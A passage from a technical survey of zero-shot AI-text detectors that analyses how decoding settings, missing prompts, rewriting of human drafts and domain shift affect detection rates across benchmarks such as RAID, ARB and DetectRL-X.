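Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured these effects in *RAID*, a benchmark of over six million generated texts from 11 models in eight domains, including news, recipes, poetry and scientific abstracts. Most of the texts are copies altered to test whether they evade detection. The unaltered part has 509,014 generated texts and 14,971 human ones. The researchers gave the models a title and a short instruction, such as to write a news article under that title, and removed the prompt from the output.

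The four decoding strategies are greedy decoding and full random sampling, each with and without a repetition penalty of 1.2. The closed models did not offer this penalty, so their texts cover only the two strategies without it. Dugan and colleagues set thresholds for each domain so that each detector flagged about 5% of the human texts. The table shows the share of unaltered machine texts that three zero-shot detectors flagged.

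| Source models and decoding | GLTR | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open chat models, greedy | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Open chat models, greedy with penalty | 68% | 75% | 87% |
| Open chat models, sampling | 84% | 96% | 100% |
| Open chat models, sampling with penalty | 38% | 41% | 61% |
| Open base models, greedy | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Open base models, greedy with penalty | 57% | 56% | 62% |
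| Open base models, sampling | 45% | 80% | 72% |
| Open base models, sampling with penalty | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Closed chat models, greedy | 81% | 96% | 99% |
| Closed chat models, sampling | 54% | 74% | 92% |

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling had little effect on Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars with the open chat models but a large effect with the base models. The difference is probably due to post-training. Yang and colleagues found that post-training concentrates a model's probabilities, so a random draw from a chat model is often the token greedy decoding would have picked.

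All three detectors caught about half a per cent of the texts that base models produced with sampling and the penalty. Since their thresholds flagged 5% of human texts, they were eight to ten times as likely to flag human text as text from these models. Dugan and colleagues summarise the penalty's effect as a loss of up to 38 points. That figure appears to be an average over groups of detectors, because Fast-DetectGPT alone lost 79 points on sampled text from base models. Trained detectors also did worse; Originality, a commercial one, fell from 89% to 51% on the same texts.

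Few people write essays with a base model under these settings, so the figures for chat models matter more in practice. Even on chat models, combining sampling with the penalty reduced Fast-DetectGPT to 41% and Binoculars to 61%.

In RAID, the scoring models differed from the source models, which could account for part of the losses. Dubois and colleagues removed that difference. They used the three-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.2 to generate texts for 2,000 of RAID's prompts under each of 37 decoding settings. Both detectors then scored the texts using that same model paired with its instruction-tuned version, but without the prompts. Some of the settings are below.

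| Setting | Mean perplexity | AUROC, Fast-DetectGPT | AUROC, Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 14 | – | – |
| Temperature 0.7 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 74 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 108 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Repetition penalty 1.2 | 547 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

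An AUROC of 0.02 means Binoculars separated human and machine texts almost perfectly but in the wrong order. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold to flag extremely high scores as well as low ones. A second threshold would not help Fast-DetectGPT under the penalty, because its scores for human and machine texts overlapped almost completely.

At temperatures above 1 and with strong penalties, much of the output was nonsense, which a reader would notice without any detector. Settings that produced text with about as varied a vocabulary as human writing are a fairer test. With k = 100, the AUROC was 0.92 for Binoculars and 0.84 for Fast-DetectGPT. With the mildest version of eta sampling, which drops tokens below a cut-off that depends on the entropy, Binoculars scored 0.77 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.78. Fluent text from a known model can therefore be fairly hard to detect even when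 the operator leaves the model's probabilities almost intact.

Across the settings, the AUROC of Binoculars had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how far a setting moved the model's probabilities from the original ones, as measured by total variation. Heavy truncation changes the probabilities a great deal, but it shifts them towards likely tokens, so its output is very easy to detect. The scoring model's average entropy over the text was a much better predictor, with a correlation of −0.91, meaning that detection was worse when entropy was higher.

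The divergence between the two scoring models had a similar correlation, −0.85. Dubois and colleagues say this is because the detectors treat a large divergence as a sign of human writing. But in the Binoculars formula, a larger divergence raises the cross-entropy in the denominator, which lowers the score and makes a text look more machine-like. More likely, strange text raises both the divergence and the surprise in the numerator, and the surprise rises faster.

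### The missing prompt

Even when the source model itself does the scoring, the missing prompt lowers the text's total log-probability by:

Σᵢ [log Q(xᵢ | prompt, cᵢ) − log Q(xᵢ | cᵢ)]

Most of this loss occurs where the text first uses something from the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a story about a capybara, and the word's first appearance has a probability of 0.5 with the prompt and 0.00001 without it. Removing the prompt raises the word's surprise by 10.8 nats, which raises the average over a 100-token text by 0.11 nats. Later mentions add much less because the word is already in the context.

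*The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (2024) compared the same detectors with and without the original prompt. Having the prompt raised the area under the curve by at least 0.1 for every zero-shot detector tested. The paper's terms "white-box" and "black-box" refer to access to the prompt, not to the source model.

Hans and colleagues call this difficulty the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and it wrote about "Dr. Capy Cosmos" and his work on black holes. The passage is unsurprising given the prompt, but without it, the words "capybara" and "astrophysics" rarely occur together, and the average surprise under Falcon was 2.20 nats, well above the mean for both the human and the machine texts in their data. A detector based on perplexity would have labelled the passage human, and DetectGPT did, scoring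 it 0.14 against a threshold of 0.17. A prompt can also make the output more predictable, as when "1, 2, 3" leads to "4, 5, 6".

Binoculars gave the capybara passage a score of 0.73, well below its threshold, and so correctly classified it as AI-written. Dividing the passage's log-perplexity of 2.20 by this score gives a cross-entropy of about 3.0 nats. The Falcon models' predictions were therefore very uncertain for such an odd story, and GPT-4's words were less surprising than words sampled from one of the models would typically have been.

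The ratio corrects for contexts that are hard to predict, but it does not recover the prompt. When the text first says "capybara", the models may predict some animal or profession with a baseline of 5 nats, while the word itself has a surprisal of 11 nats. The remaining 6 nats still count as evidence of a human writer. The correction works best when a prompt introduces a few odd elements early and the model then continues in its usual style, and it helps less when the prompt keeps supplying content that the detector could not predict.

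Changing only the style of the request had little effect on detection in tests by Hans and colleagues. They asked a Llama 2 chat model to write like the astronomer Carl Sagan, to avoid robotic-sounding words or to talk like a pirate. The pirate style had the largest effect, lowering the catch rate by one percentage point. In a large collection of responses to varied instructions, Binoculars caught 92% of the texts by GPT-3 and 90% of those by GPT-4.

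These prompts described a style without including any human writing. Thorat and Caines built a dataset using prompts that include one or more human texts as examples, as a user might do to match the tone of earlier reports. Many existing detectors did much worse on this dataset. Thorat and Caines also note that RAID's prompts contain no examples, so its results may overstate how well detectors work on text written this way.

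### Scoring with a generic prompt

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Response, Always a Response*, tried to make up for the missing prompt without guessing what it was. (They are a different group from the one behind Fast-DetectGPT.) Their detector, EchoPrompt, places the same short passage before every text. The passage tells the scoring model that it is an AI assistant and that what follows is content it wrote in response to a user's request. An instruction-tuned model then scores the text with this passage, g, in front of it, and the base version of the same model scores the text alone:

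EchoPrompt = (1/L) Σᵢ [log Q_inst(xᵢ | g, cᵢ) − log Q_base(xᵢ | cᵢ)]

A high score indicates machine text. The base model's log-probability is the baseline, so common phrases that both models predict easily contribute little. The method restores the general context in which an assistant writes but not the specific request, so it would not make a word from the request, such as "capybara", more predictable to the scoring model.

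With the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 models as scorers, EchoPrompt had an average AUROC of 0.956 over five test sets, compared with 0.901 for Binoculars and 0.896 for Fast-DetectGPT. IRM, which also compares an instruction-tuned model with its base model, reached 0.949, so much of EchoPrompt's improvement over Binoculars seems to come from that comparison. EchoPrompt's lead over IRM was clearer at a 1% false-positive rate, where EchoPrompt caught 82% of machine texts and IRM caught 73%.

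Compared with an empty prefix, the added passage raised the AUROC by more than 12 points when a small Qwen model did the scoring and by more than five with Llama 3.1. The statement that the text answered a user's request helped most, while the statement that the model was an assistant had little effect. The passage also raised the likelihood of machine texts more than that of human texts when a single base model did all the scoring, so the effect does not depend on comparing two models.

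The method might flag anything that reads like an answer. Bao, Ren and colleagues tested this on questions that both people and ChatGPT had answered, and the AUROC averaged 0.987. This suggests that the method can tell the two apart, but they had chosen the wording of the passage using other examples from the same collection, and all the machine answers came from ChatGPT.

EchoPrompt was weaker on text that did not begin as a response. On RAID's base and completion models, its AUROC was 0.825. It was also weaker on short texts, with an average AUROC of 0.758 on those of up to 40 words.

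### Free writing and rewriting

When someone asks a model to improve a draft, the missing prompt contains the whole human text. Perrone and Romano designed ARB to compare this situation with free writing. They started from 1,800 human texts, divided equally among news articles, stories and web pages. Four open instruction-tuned models, with three to nine billion parameters, then produced three texts for each one:

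- a new text on the same topic, written without the human version
- a rewrite of the human text
- a rewrite of the model's own new text.

The rewriting instructions were to keep the meaning, facts, names and approximate length, but change the wording and sentence structure where possible. All the texts were sampled at temperature 0.7, with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 40. These settings favour likely tokens, so they should have made detection relatively easy. Fast-DetectGPT used a pair of Llama 3 models, and Binoculars used its default Falcon pair. The table shows the share of texts caught at a 1% false-positive rate, followed by the AUROC.

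| Type of text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Free writing | 91%, 0.99 | 94%, 0.98 |
| Model rewrites its own text | 78%, 0.97 | 83%, 0.95 |
| Model rewrites a human text | 31%, 0.87 | 15%, 0.67 |

The human texts, models and scorers were the same in each row, so the drop cannot come from a newer source model or an unfamiliar domain. Rewriting alone cannot explain it either, because both detectors still caught most of the machine texts that a model had rewritten. RADAR, a trained classifier, showed the same pattern, catching 67% of free writing, 65% of rewritten machine text and 12% of rewritten human text.

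The derivation for mismatched models explains why it matters who wrote the original draft. If the draft has "mug", a model that must preserve its facts will give "mug" a high probability, even if it would have written "cup" on its own. The rewriting model's entropy is therefore low, but the scoring model doesn't see the draft and still gives "mug" a low probability. As a result, the output keeps much of the surprisal of the human's choices. The same happens with names, figures, technical terms and the order of ideas.

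As a rough illustration, suppose that 60% of the words come from the human draft and have the toy human average surprise of 1.12 nats. The other 40% are the model's own and average 0.50 nats, like the sharper source in the earlier example. The mixture averages 0.87 nats, which is closer to the human average than to the model's. When a model rewrites its own text, the words it keeps were already likely choices, so the score changes much less.

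Measurements of the rewrites fit this account. The overlap between the vocabularies of a human text and its rewrite averaged 0.46, where 0 means no shared words and 1 means identical vocabularies. If the two vocabularies were the same size, about 63% of the distinct words in each text would also occur in the other. Some of these are words such as "the" that any two texts share, so the figure overstates how many of the author's own word choices survive.

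The models also changed human texts more heavily than their own, with an average edit distance of 0.60 compared with 0.35, on a scale where 0 means no change. Perrone and Romano therefore caution that their figures do not isolate the effect of who wrote the original. But this difference probably does not explain the low catch rates, because heavier rewriting replaces more of the human's words with the model's, which should make the result easier to detect.

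ARB used ordinary prose and older models, so its results suggest that rewriting alone is much of the reason detectors caught so few of the rewritten *PNAS* abstracts. Newer models and scientific prose may explain the rest, although the two tests used different rewriting procedures.

Whether these low catch rates count as failures depends on what the detector is meant to catch. A rewritten human text has a person's content and partly a model's wording. If a school forbids that kind of help, catching 15% or 31% of cases is a poor result. If the school allows it, the students the detector flags face wrongful accusations, at a rate many times the 1% for which the school set its threshold.

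## Why a change of domain narrows the gap between human and machine text

Changing the source model, its sampling settings or its prompt affects only the machine texts. A change of domain also affects the human texts, so both sides of the cross-entropy gap can move at once. In early work on zero-shot detection, Bao and colleagues claimed that zero-shot classifiers are immune to such changes. They reasoned that a detector without training examples has no topics to overfit and must rely on features common to all machine text.

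### The evidence for immunity

The claim drew on tests in which DetectGPT still worked on German news and biomedical answers while OpenAI's trained classifiers did badly. Mitchell and colleagues used 200 texts from each dataset and a multilingual version of T5 to rewrite the German ones. They say the change of language left DetectGPT's accuracy mostly unaffected. But the source model also scored the texts in these tests, which protects a detector from much of the effect of a new domain. A model that can write German news can also predict it, so KL(S‖Q) stays close to zero. In ordinary use, the scorer may be far worse than the source at predicting text from the new domain.

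The results for larger source models already included some losses on biomedical answers. In the table, log-likelihood and DetectGPT used GPT-3's own probabilities, while Fast-DetectGPT used GPT-J and GPT-Neo. RoBERTa-large is one of OpenAI's trained classifiers.

| Detector and source model | News | Stories | Biomedical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, GPT-3 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| DetectGPT, GPT-3 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
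| RoBERTa-large, GPT-3 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, ChatGPT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| GPTZero, ChatGPT | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, GPT-4 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| GPTZero, GPT-4 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

DetectGPT's score barely dropped on GPT-3's biomedical answers, but plain log-likelihood's dropped a good deal. On ChatGPT's text, Fast-DetectGPT fell short of a perfect score by 0.01 on news and 0.10 on biomedical answers, where it barely beat GPTZero. These figures support the narrower claim that zero-shot detectors transferred better than classifiers trained on GPT-2's output. They also mix the effects of domain and task, because the base models continued the opening of a news article or story but answered a question in the biomedical set.

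### Three ways a domain can close the gap

Likelihood-based detection works as long as the average surprise of human text, H(P) + KL(P‖Q), is clearly higher than that of machine text, H(S) + KL(S‖Q), where P is the distribution of human text, S is the source model's and Q is the scorer's. A new domain can reduce the difference by making human writing more predictable, by making both kinds of text unfamiliar to the scorer, or by restricting the source model's wording.

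Contracts, statutes and standard forms reuse the same phrases, so their writers choose among fewer words and H(P) falls. Memorised text is the extreme case. A famous passage has only one correct continuation, so H(P) is close to zero. A scorer that has memorised the passage gives that continuation nearly all its probability, so KL(P‖Q) is also close to zero. This is why even Binoculars labelled the US Constitution as machine-written.

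Unfamiliar vocabulary raises both KL(P‖Q) and KL(S‖Q). If they rise equally, the average gap stays the same, but detection can still get worse because scores vary more from text to text. Suppose human texts average 3.0 nats of surprise and machine texts 2.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each group. If the scores follow normal distributions, the AUROC is 0.92. If technical terms then add one nat to both averages and double the standard deviations, because some texts contain many such terms and others few, the gap is still 0.8 nats but the AUROC falls to 0.76. Separately, any threshold chosen on ordinary text would now be too low. If the source knows the domain's terms and uses them as specialists do, the average surprise of its text may also rise more than that of human text, because KL(S‖Q) started lower, and this would narrow the gap.

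A domain with strict conventions restricts both the source and the human writers. H(S) falls, which would help detection if nothing else changed, but H(P) usually starts higher, so it can fall further. In the tea example, the human writers average 1.12 nats and the sharpest source 0.50, a gap of 0.62. If convention fixes 60% of the words in a document, the texts can differ only in the other 40%, and the average gap shrinks to 0.25. Rewriting a human draft has a similar effect, but the draft determines the shared words instead of convention.

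Subtracting or dividing by a baseline removes only some of this effect. If the scoring model has learned a fixed phrase, the phrase's surprisal and entropy are both near zero, so it adds almost nothing to Fast-DetectGPT's numerator. With 60% of its words fixed, a 400-token document gives about as much evidence as 160 tokens of free prose, and a score of 4 would fall to about 2.5. If the model has not learned the phrase, each fixed word has a higher surprisal than the baseline predicts, which makes a machine text that uses the phrase correctly look more human.

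### Writers with a limited vocabulary

People writing in a second language may be more likely to be falsely accused of using AI, for the same reason as people writing to a formula. A learner with a small vocabulary chooses among fewer words, which lowers H(P) and moves their scores towards those of machine texts. Liang and colleagues raised this issue with the detectors then available in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-native English Writers* (2023).

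The developers of the two curvature methods read that paper differently. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that it had not covered DetectGPT, and saw an advantage in zero-shot detectors because they generalise to any text from the source model. That is a weak defence, because catching machine text reliably does not prevent a detector from falsely flagging human text. Bao and colleagues warned that Fast-DetectGPT might inherit biases from its language models, and suggested replacing them with models trained on more varied writing. Neither paper measured how often its own detector flags learners' essays.

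Curvature may wrongly flag fewer learners' essays than likelihood does. If the scorer adjusts to a writer's simple language, its predictions become more certain, and the lower entropy offsets the lower surprise. The offset fails if a learner picks the word the scorer ranks as most likely more often than the scorer's probabilities imply. Training the scorer on more learners' writing should correct this for curvature, because the scorer's entropy would then match the actual surprise of their text. The same training could make plain likelihood flag more learners' essays, because better predictions would lower the surprise of those essays even further.

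### A theorem about domain shift

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *DivScore*, offered a formal explanation for failures in specialised domains. In the notation used so far, their theorem concerns the quantity

δ = KL(P‖S) − KL(Q‖S)

and states that the AUROC of any likelihood-based detector rises with δ. Detection should then be easy when the source differs greatly from human writers and only slightly from the scorer. In medicine or law, they argue, the source may write more like human specialists than like a general-purpose scorer, so the first divergence shrinks relative to the second.

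The proof begins by assuming that the scores of human texts follow a normal distribution with mean μ_P and standard deviation σ_P, and those of machine texts another with mean μ_S and standard deviation σ_S. When low scores indicate machine text, it follows that

AUROC = Φ((μ_P − μ_S) / √(σ_P² + σ_S²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This step is sound, and it is the formula behind the figures of 0.92 and 0.76 above. The theorem then needs the difference between the means to equal δ, and here the proof has gaps.

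It sets μ_P to H(P) + KL(P‖S) and μ_S to H(Q) + KL(Q‖S), subtracts the second from the first, and drops the term H(P) − H(Q) without comment. It also reverses the roles of scorer and source in both means. H(Q) + KL(Q‖S) is the average surprise of the scorer's text under the source model, but a detector measures the surprise of the source's text under the scorer. If the source and the scorer are the same model, the reversal makes no difference, and δ matches the true cross-entropy gap except for the missing H(P) − H(Q).

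Those entropies matter most when human writing is formulaic. Suppose the tea sentence comes from a manual whose human writers choose "cup" 90% of the time, "pot" 8% and "mug" 2%, and the source is identical to Q. Then δ is 0.12, and the theorem predicts an AUROC above 0.5. But the human text averages 0.50 nats of surprise and the machine text 0.80, so likelihood ranks the human text as more machine-like than the machine text.

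The proof has two further limits. Chen and colleagues derive the result for entropy and extend it to likelihood by asserting that both rank texts identically, but in the tea example the entropy is 0.80 whichever word comes next, while the likelihood depends on the word. The proof also covers only scores that rise or fall steadily with likelihood, which excludes Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and the detector they propose. They also report no estimates of δ for real models. The theorem therefore describes an association that holds if entropies and spreads stay fixed, not a general law. Its central intuition is still right, because the cross-entropy gap vanishes as the source's choices approach those of human writers, whichever model does the scoring.

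### Medical and legal texts

Chen and colleagues tested detectors on four collections, with 1,000 human texts from each. Two contain documents, one of hospital notes from the MIMIC database and the other of Australian legislation and court decisions. For these, a model continued each document from its first third, and the detectors had to distinguish the continuation from the remaining two thirds of the original. The other two contain answers to questions, one from biomedical papers (PubMedQA) and the other from a legal forum on Stack Exchange. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars ran with their usual scoring models. Each cell gives the AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT and then that of Binoculars.

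| Source model | Hospital notes | Biomedical answers | Australian legal documents | Legal forum answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.88, 0.95 | 0.46, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.95 |
| o3-mini | 0.90, 0.95 | 0.78, 0.85 | 0.72, 0.57 | 0.59, 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.99, 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.65, 0.55 | 0.54, 0.88 |

On GPT-4o's text, both detectors did very well on hospital notes and worse than guessing on the Australian documents. But Binoculars separated DeepSeek-V3's text from human text almost perfectly on the Australian documents. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of human texts, it caught 74.5% of DeepSeek-V3's continuations and 0.5% of GPT-4o's. The human documents and the scorer were the same, so the difference must come from H(S) + KL(S‖Q). Predictable human writing makes machine text harder to detect, but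 a source's text can still be detected if it is even more predictable. Chen and colleagues called each model through an online service, so differences in sampling settings may have contributed to the result.

Which domain is hardest also depends on the generating model. For Fast-DetectGPT, the Australian documents were hardest when GPT-4o generated the text, but the legal forum was hardest when o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1 did.

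Plain log-likelihood, scored by Mistral-7B (an open model newer than GPT-Neo), detected biomedical answers most easily, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 for all four sources. In the tests on GPT-3, these answers had been the hardest for it to detect. The studies used different source models, scorers and prompts, so the two results do not contradict each other. The high AUROCs show that technical vocabulary by itself need not prevent detection.

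Entropy measurements help explain why detection is harder in some collections. The table gives the average entropy of an instruction-tuned Mistral model's predictions, in nats per token, on human and machine texts. The last column gives the AUROC of log-likelihood, averaged over the four sources.

| Collection | Entropy, human texts | Entropy, machine texts | Difference | AUROC, log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
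| Biomedical answers | 2.07 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| Legal forum answers | 1.72 | 1.13 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Hospital notes | 1.24 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Australian legal documents | 1.35 | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The machine texts had nearly the same entropy in every collection, while the entropy of the human texts varied widely. Most of the narrowing therefore came from changes in the human texts, which fits the explanation that clinical and legal documents follow set patterns. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to both kinds of text being unlike the scoring models' training data. The entropies offer little support for this explanation but don't rule it out, because a model's predictions can have low entropy and still be wrong.

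The last two rows also show why the average gap is not enough to predict how well a detector will work. Hospital notes and Australian documents had almost the same difference in entropy, but log-likelihood did far worse on the Australian documents, where the standard deviations were about twice as large (0.29 and 0.22, against 0.15 and 0.11 for the hospital notes).

The task may explain part of this pattern. In both collections with a small difference, the model continued a human document, so it had several paragraphs of the original style to imitate. The two with a large difference used question answering, where a chat model could write in its usual manner. Testing the same domain with the tasks swapped, for example by having a model write court decisions from a short summary, would separate the effect of the task from that of the domain.

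### What a domain-adapted scorer learned

To improve detection in these domains, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a general model, Mistral-7B, on DeepSeek-R1's answers to about 22,000 medical and 24,000 legal questions, 26.5 million tokens in all. Their detector, also called DivScore, divides the fine-tuned model's entropy on a text by the cross-entropy between the general model and the fine-tuned one. Low values indicate machine text. The method uses no labelled human texts, but it does train on text known to be machine-generated, so it is a borderline case of zero-shot detection.

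DivScore's AUROC averaged above 0.99 across the four sources and four collections, compared with 0.85 for Binoculars. On GPT-4o's continuations of the Australian documents, DivScore reached 0.99. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected on average 64 percentage points more of the machine texts than Binoculars did, although that threshold depends on a single human text out of 1,000.

Domain knowledge probably accounts for little of this improvement. Without any specialised training, the same formula with a pair of general Mistral models had an average AUROC of about 0.93, so roughly half of the gain over Binoculars came from the newer models and the different formula. The rest did not depend on training in the matching field. A version adapted only to medicine caught 81% of GPT-4o's continuations of Australian legal documents, while a version adapted only to law caught 67%.

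In the most informative comparison, training on human medical and legal writing instead of DeepSeek-R1's answers lowered the average AUROC to between 0.81 and 0.84, well below that of the pair with no specialised training. This suggests that unfamiliar subject matter was not the main obstacle, since training on human text from those fields should have helped too if it were. The cross-entropy gap may have narrowed because training on human text lowers KL(P‖Q), which makes human writing look more machine-like. Training on a chat model's answers instead lowers KL(S‖Q), if other chat models write in a similar way. Large scorers failed on text from small models for much the same reason.

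DeepSeek-R1 was both the teacher and one of the four sources, so the test favoured the method in that case. This overlap cannot explain the results on GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were almost as good. The adaptation weakened the method on some general text. With GPT-4o as the source, DivScore had an AUROC of 0.78 on Reddit answers and 0.91 on Wikipedia-style text, compared with 0.87 and 0.98 for Binoculars. On answers to open questions, DivScore did better, at 0.96 against 0.81. The performance of a scorer adapted to one style of machine answer therefore still depends on the kind of text it is given.

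### Comparisons across several domains

Larger benchmarks cover more kinds of text, but their averages can hide how a domain affects zero-shot scores. In *DetectRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 3.46 million texts in eight languages and six domains, including news, novels, academic writing and search-engine marketing. They concluded that new domains are a bigger problem for detectors than new source models.

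That conclusion concerns detectors trained on labelled text. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over the human and machine classes. Flagging every text as machine-written would score about 33, and random guessing about 50.

| Detector | Same mix of domains and sources | New domain | New source model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 66.9 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| LRR | 69.1 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
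| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 |
| Binoculars | 75.9 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained | 100.0 | 94.8 | 99.2 |
| mDeBERTa, trained | 100.0 | 96.0 | 99.3 |

The trained classifiers lost four to five points on new domains and less than one on new source models. The four zero-shot detectors lost at most about two points in either case. These small losses are weaker evidence for the old claim of immunity than they appear, because Fast-DetectGPT started only slightly above guessing and could hardly lose much. The first column also already reflects the variety of domains and languages, because Wu and colleagues chose one threshold for the whole mixture. A detector that needs a different threshold for novels than for news already scores lower there, and testing it on a new domain lowers its score little further. The zero-shot results therefore reflect the difficulty of using one threshold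 everywhere more than how well the scores separate texts within each domain.

A more revealing measure is AUROC for each domain, with the task and source models held constant. *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for rerunning published detectors, reports these figures. Six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4o, polished human-written news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories in one set of tests and rewrote them in another. The averages below cover all six models for polishing but only five for rewriting, because GPT-4o's rewrites of the Wikipedia texts were unavailable.

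| Detector and task | News | Wikipedia | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, polishing | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, polishing | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Fast-DetectGPT, rewriting | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

News was the hardest domain in every row and stories the easiest, with a difference of about 0.25. The toolkit is unlikely to explain a difference this large, because its averages for three simple scores on rewritten news differed from the published ones by only 0.06 to 0.09. A likely reason is that the Reddit users who wrote the stories vary their wording more than BBC journalists do. This would raise H(P) and make a model's changes towards more usual wording easier to detect. Measuring the entropy of the human texts would test this explanation, but Ebrahimi and colleagues did not do so.

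The task mattered even more than the domain. When the same six models wrote news articles freely, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.97, which made freely written news easier to detect than polished stories. A benchmark that used free writing for news and polishing for stories would reverse the order of the two domains.

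## Why a threshold set on one kind of text fails on another

A threshold chosen on news articles may be wrong for contracts or student essays, even if the detector ranks machine texts above human ones within each kind. A new threshold can correct that error, but it can't help if the detector no longer ranks the texts correctly. A low catch rate alone doesn't show which problem the detector has.

### Poor rankings and misplaced thresholds

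Suppose a detector's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and higher scores indicate machine text. On news, human texts average 0 and machine texts average 3. The user sets the threshold at 2.33 to flag 1% of human texts. The table shows how the same threshold performs when the averages change.

| Kind of text | Human mean | Machine mean | AUROC | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
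|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Both means fall by 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.98 | under 0.01% | 20% |
| Both means rise by 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.98 | 20% | 99% |
| Only the machine mean falls | 0 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1% | 3% |

When both means move together, moving the threshold by 1.5 in the same direction restores the original rates, with 1% of human texts flagged and 75% of machine texts caught. When only the machine mean falls, no threshold works well, because one low enough to catch 75% of the machine texts would also flag 57% of the human ones.

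Plain log-likelihood is especially prone to shifts in the mean scores of both human and machine text, for instance when the vocabulary is unfamiliar. The baselines should keep human texts near 0 in Fast-DetectGPT and near 1 in Binoculars, but only on text like the scoring model's training data. On other text, the model may be overconfident, which makes human texts look more human than usual, or underconfident, which makes them look machine-written.

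### Evidence from fixed thresholds

Early results suggested that one threshold might work in every domain, but they covered only GPT-Neo in the white-box setting, where the same model writes and scores the machine texts. Mitchell and colleagues plotted DetectGPT's perturbation discrepancy for human texts and GPT-Neo's texts from four datasets. They observed that a threshold slightly below 0.1 separated the two groups in all four, which they considered important because a user may not know a text's domain in advance. The plots give no catch rate or false-positive rate at that threshold, and they do not show whether it works for text from unknown sources.

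Later results varied far more. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) tested two zero-shot detectors on RAID, on academic abstracts from CHEAT, and on M4, which covers several domains, languages and source models. Each cell gives the share of machine texts caught, followed by the share of human texts flagged.

| Collection | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
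| RAID | 2%, 0.35% | 80%, 10.9% |
| CHEAT | 9%, 0.32% | 99.5%, 4.7% |
| M4 | 0%, 0.02% | 44%, 1.8% |

Sandhan and colleagues report neither AUROC nor the thresholds, so the table shows only one operating point for each detector and collection. Fast-DetectGPT's threshold was clearly higher than the scores of almost all texts, human or machine. On CHEAT, its scores still distinguished the two somewhat, and it flagged machine texts about 28 times as often as human ones. On M4, it flagged too few texts to show how well it ranks machine texts above human ones.

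Outside evidence suggests that the threshold was largely responsible for the poor result on RAID. When Dugan and colleagues set a separate threshold for each RAID domain, at a false-positive rate of about 5%, Fast-DetectGPT caught between 74% and 99% of the unaltered texts that chat models wrote without a repetition penalty. A catch rate of 2% is therefore a poor measure of how well the detector could separate RAID's AI-written texts from its human ones.

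If human and machine scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the two rates give a rough estimate of how far apart the average scores are. By this estimate, Binoculars separated the averages by about 2.1 standard deviations on RAID, 2.0 on M4 and 4.3 on CHEAT. Because the separation is nearly the same on RAID and M4, the fall in catch rate from 80% on RAID to 44% on M4 may come mostly from the threshold's position relative to the human texts. The estimate is only an indication, because scores from collections that mix many sources and domains rarely follow normal distributions. Sandhan and colleagues also conclude that these detectors are highly sensitive to the choice of scoring model, but the comparison does not vary that choice.

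An earlier study of short news-like posts, *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World* (Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2024), measured how often detectors wrongly flag human writing when the news source changes. The researchers set each detector's threshold to flag about 5% of human-written CNN articles, cut to 500 characters, and then applied it to 10,000 human-written BBC articles. Fast-DetectGPT still flagged 5%. Two classifiers that the researchers had trained on CNN articles and machine-written versions of them flagged 32% and 40% of the BBC articles, up from 4% and 6% on CNN.

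This result supports the claim that zero-shot detectors transfer better than trained ones, but only between two similar kinds of news. Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues also did not generate machine versions of the BBC articles, so the catch rate could have changed even though the false-positive rate held steady.

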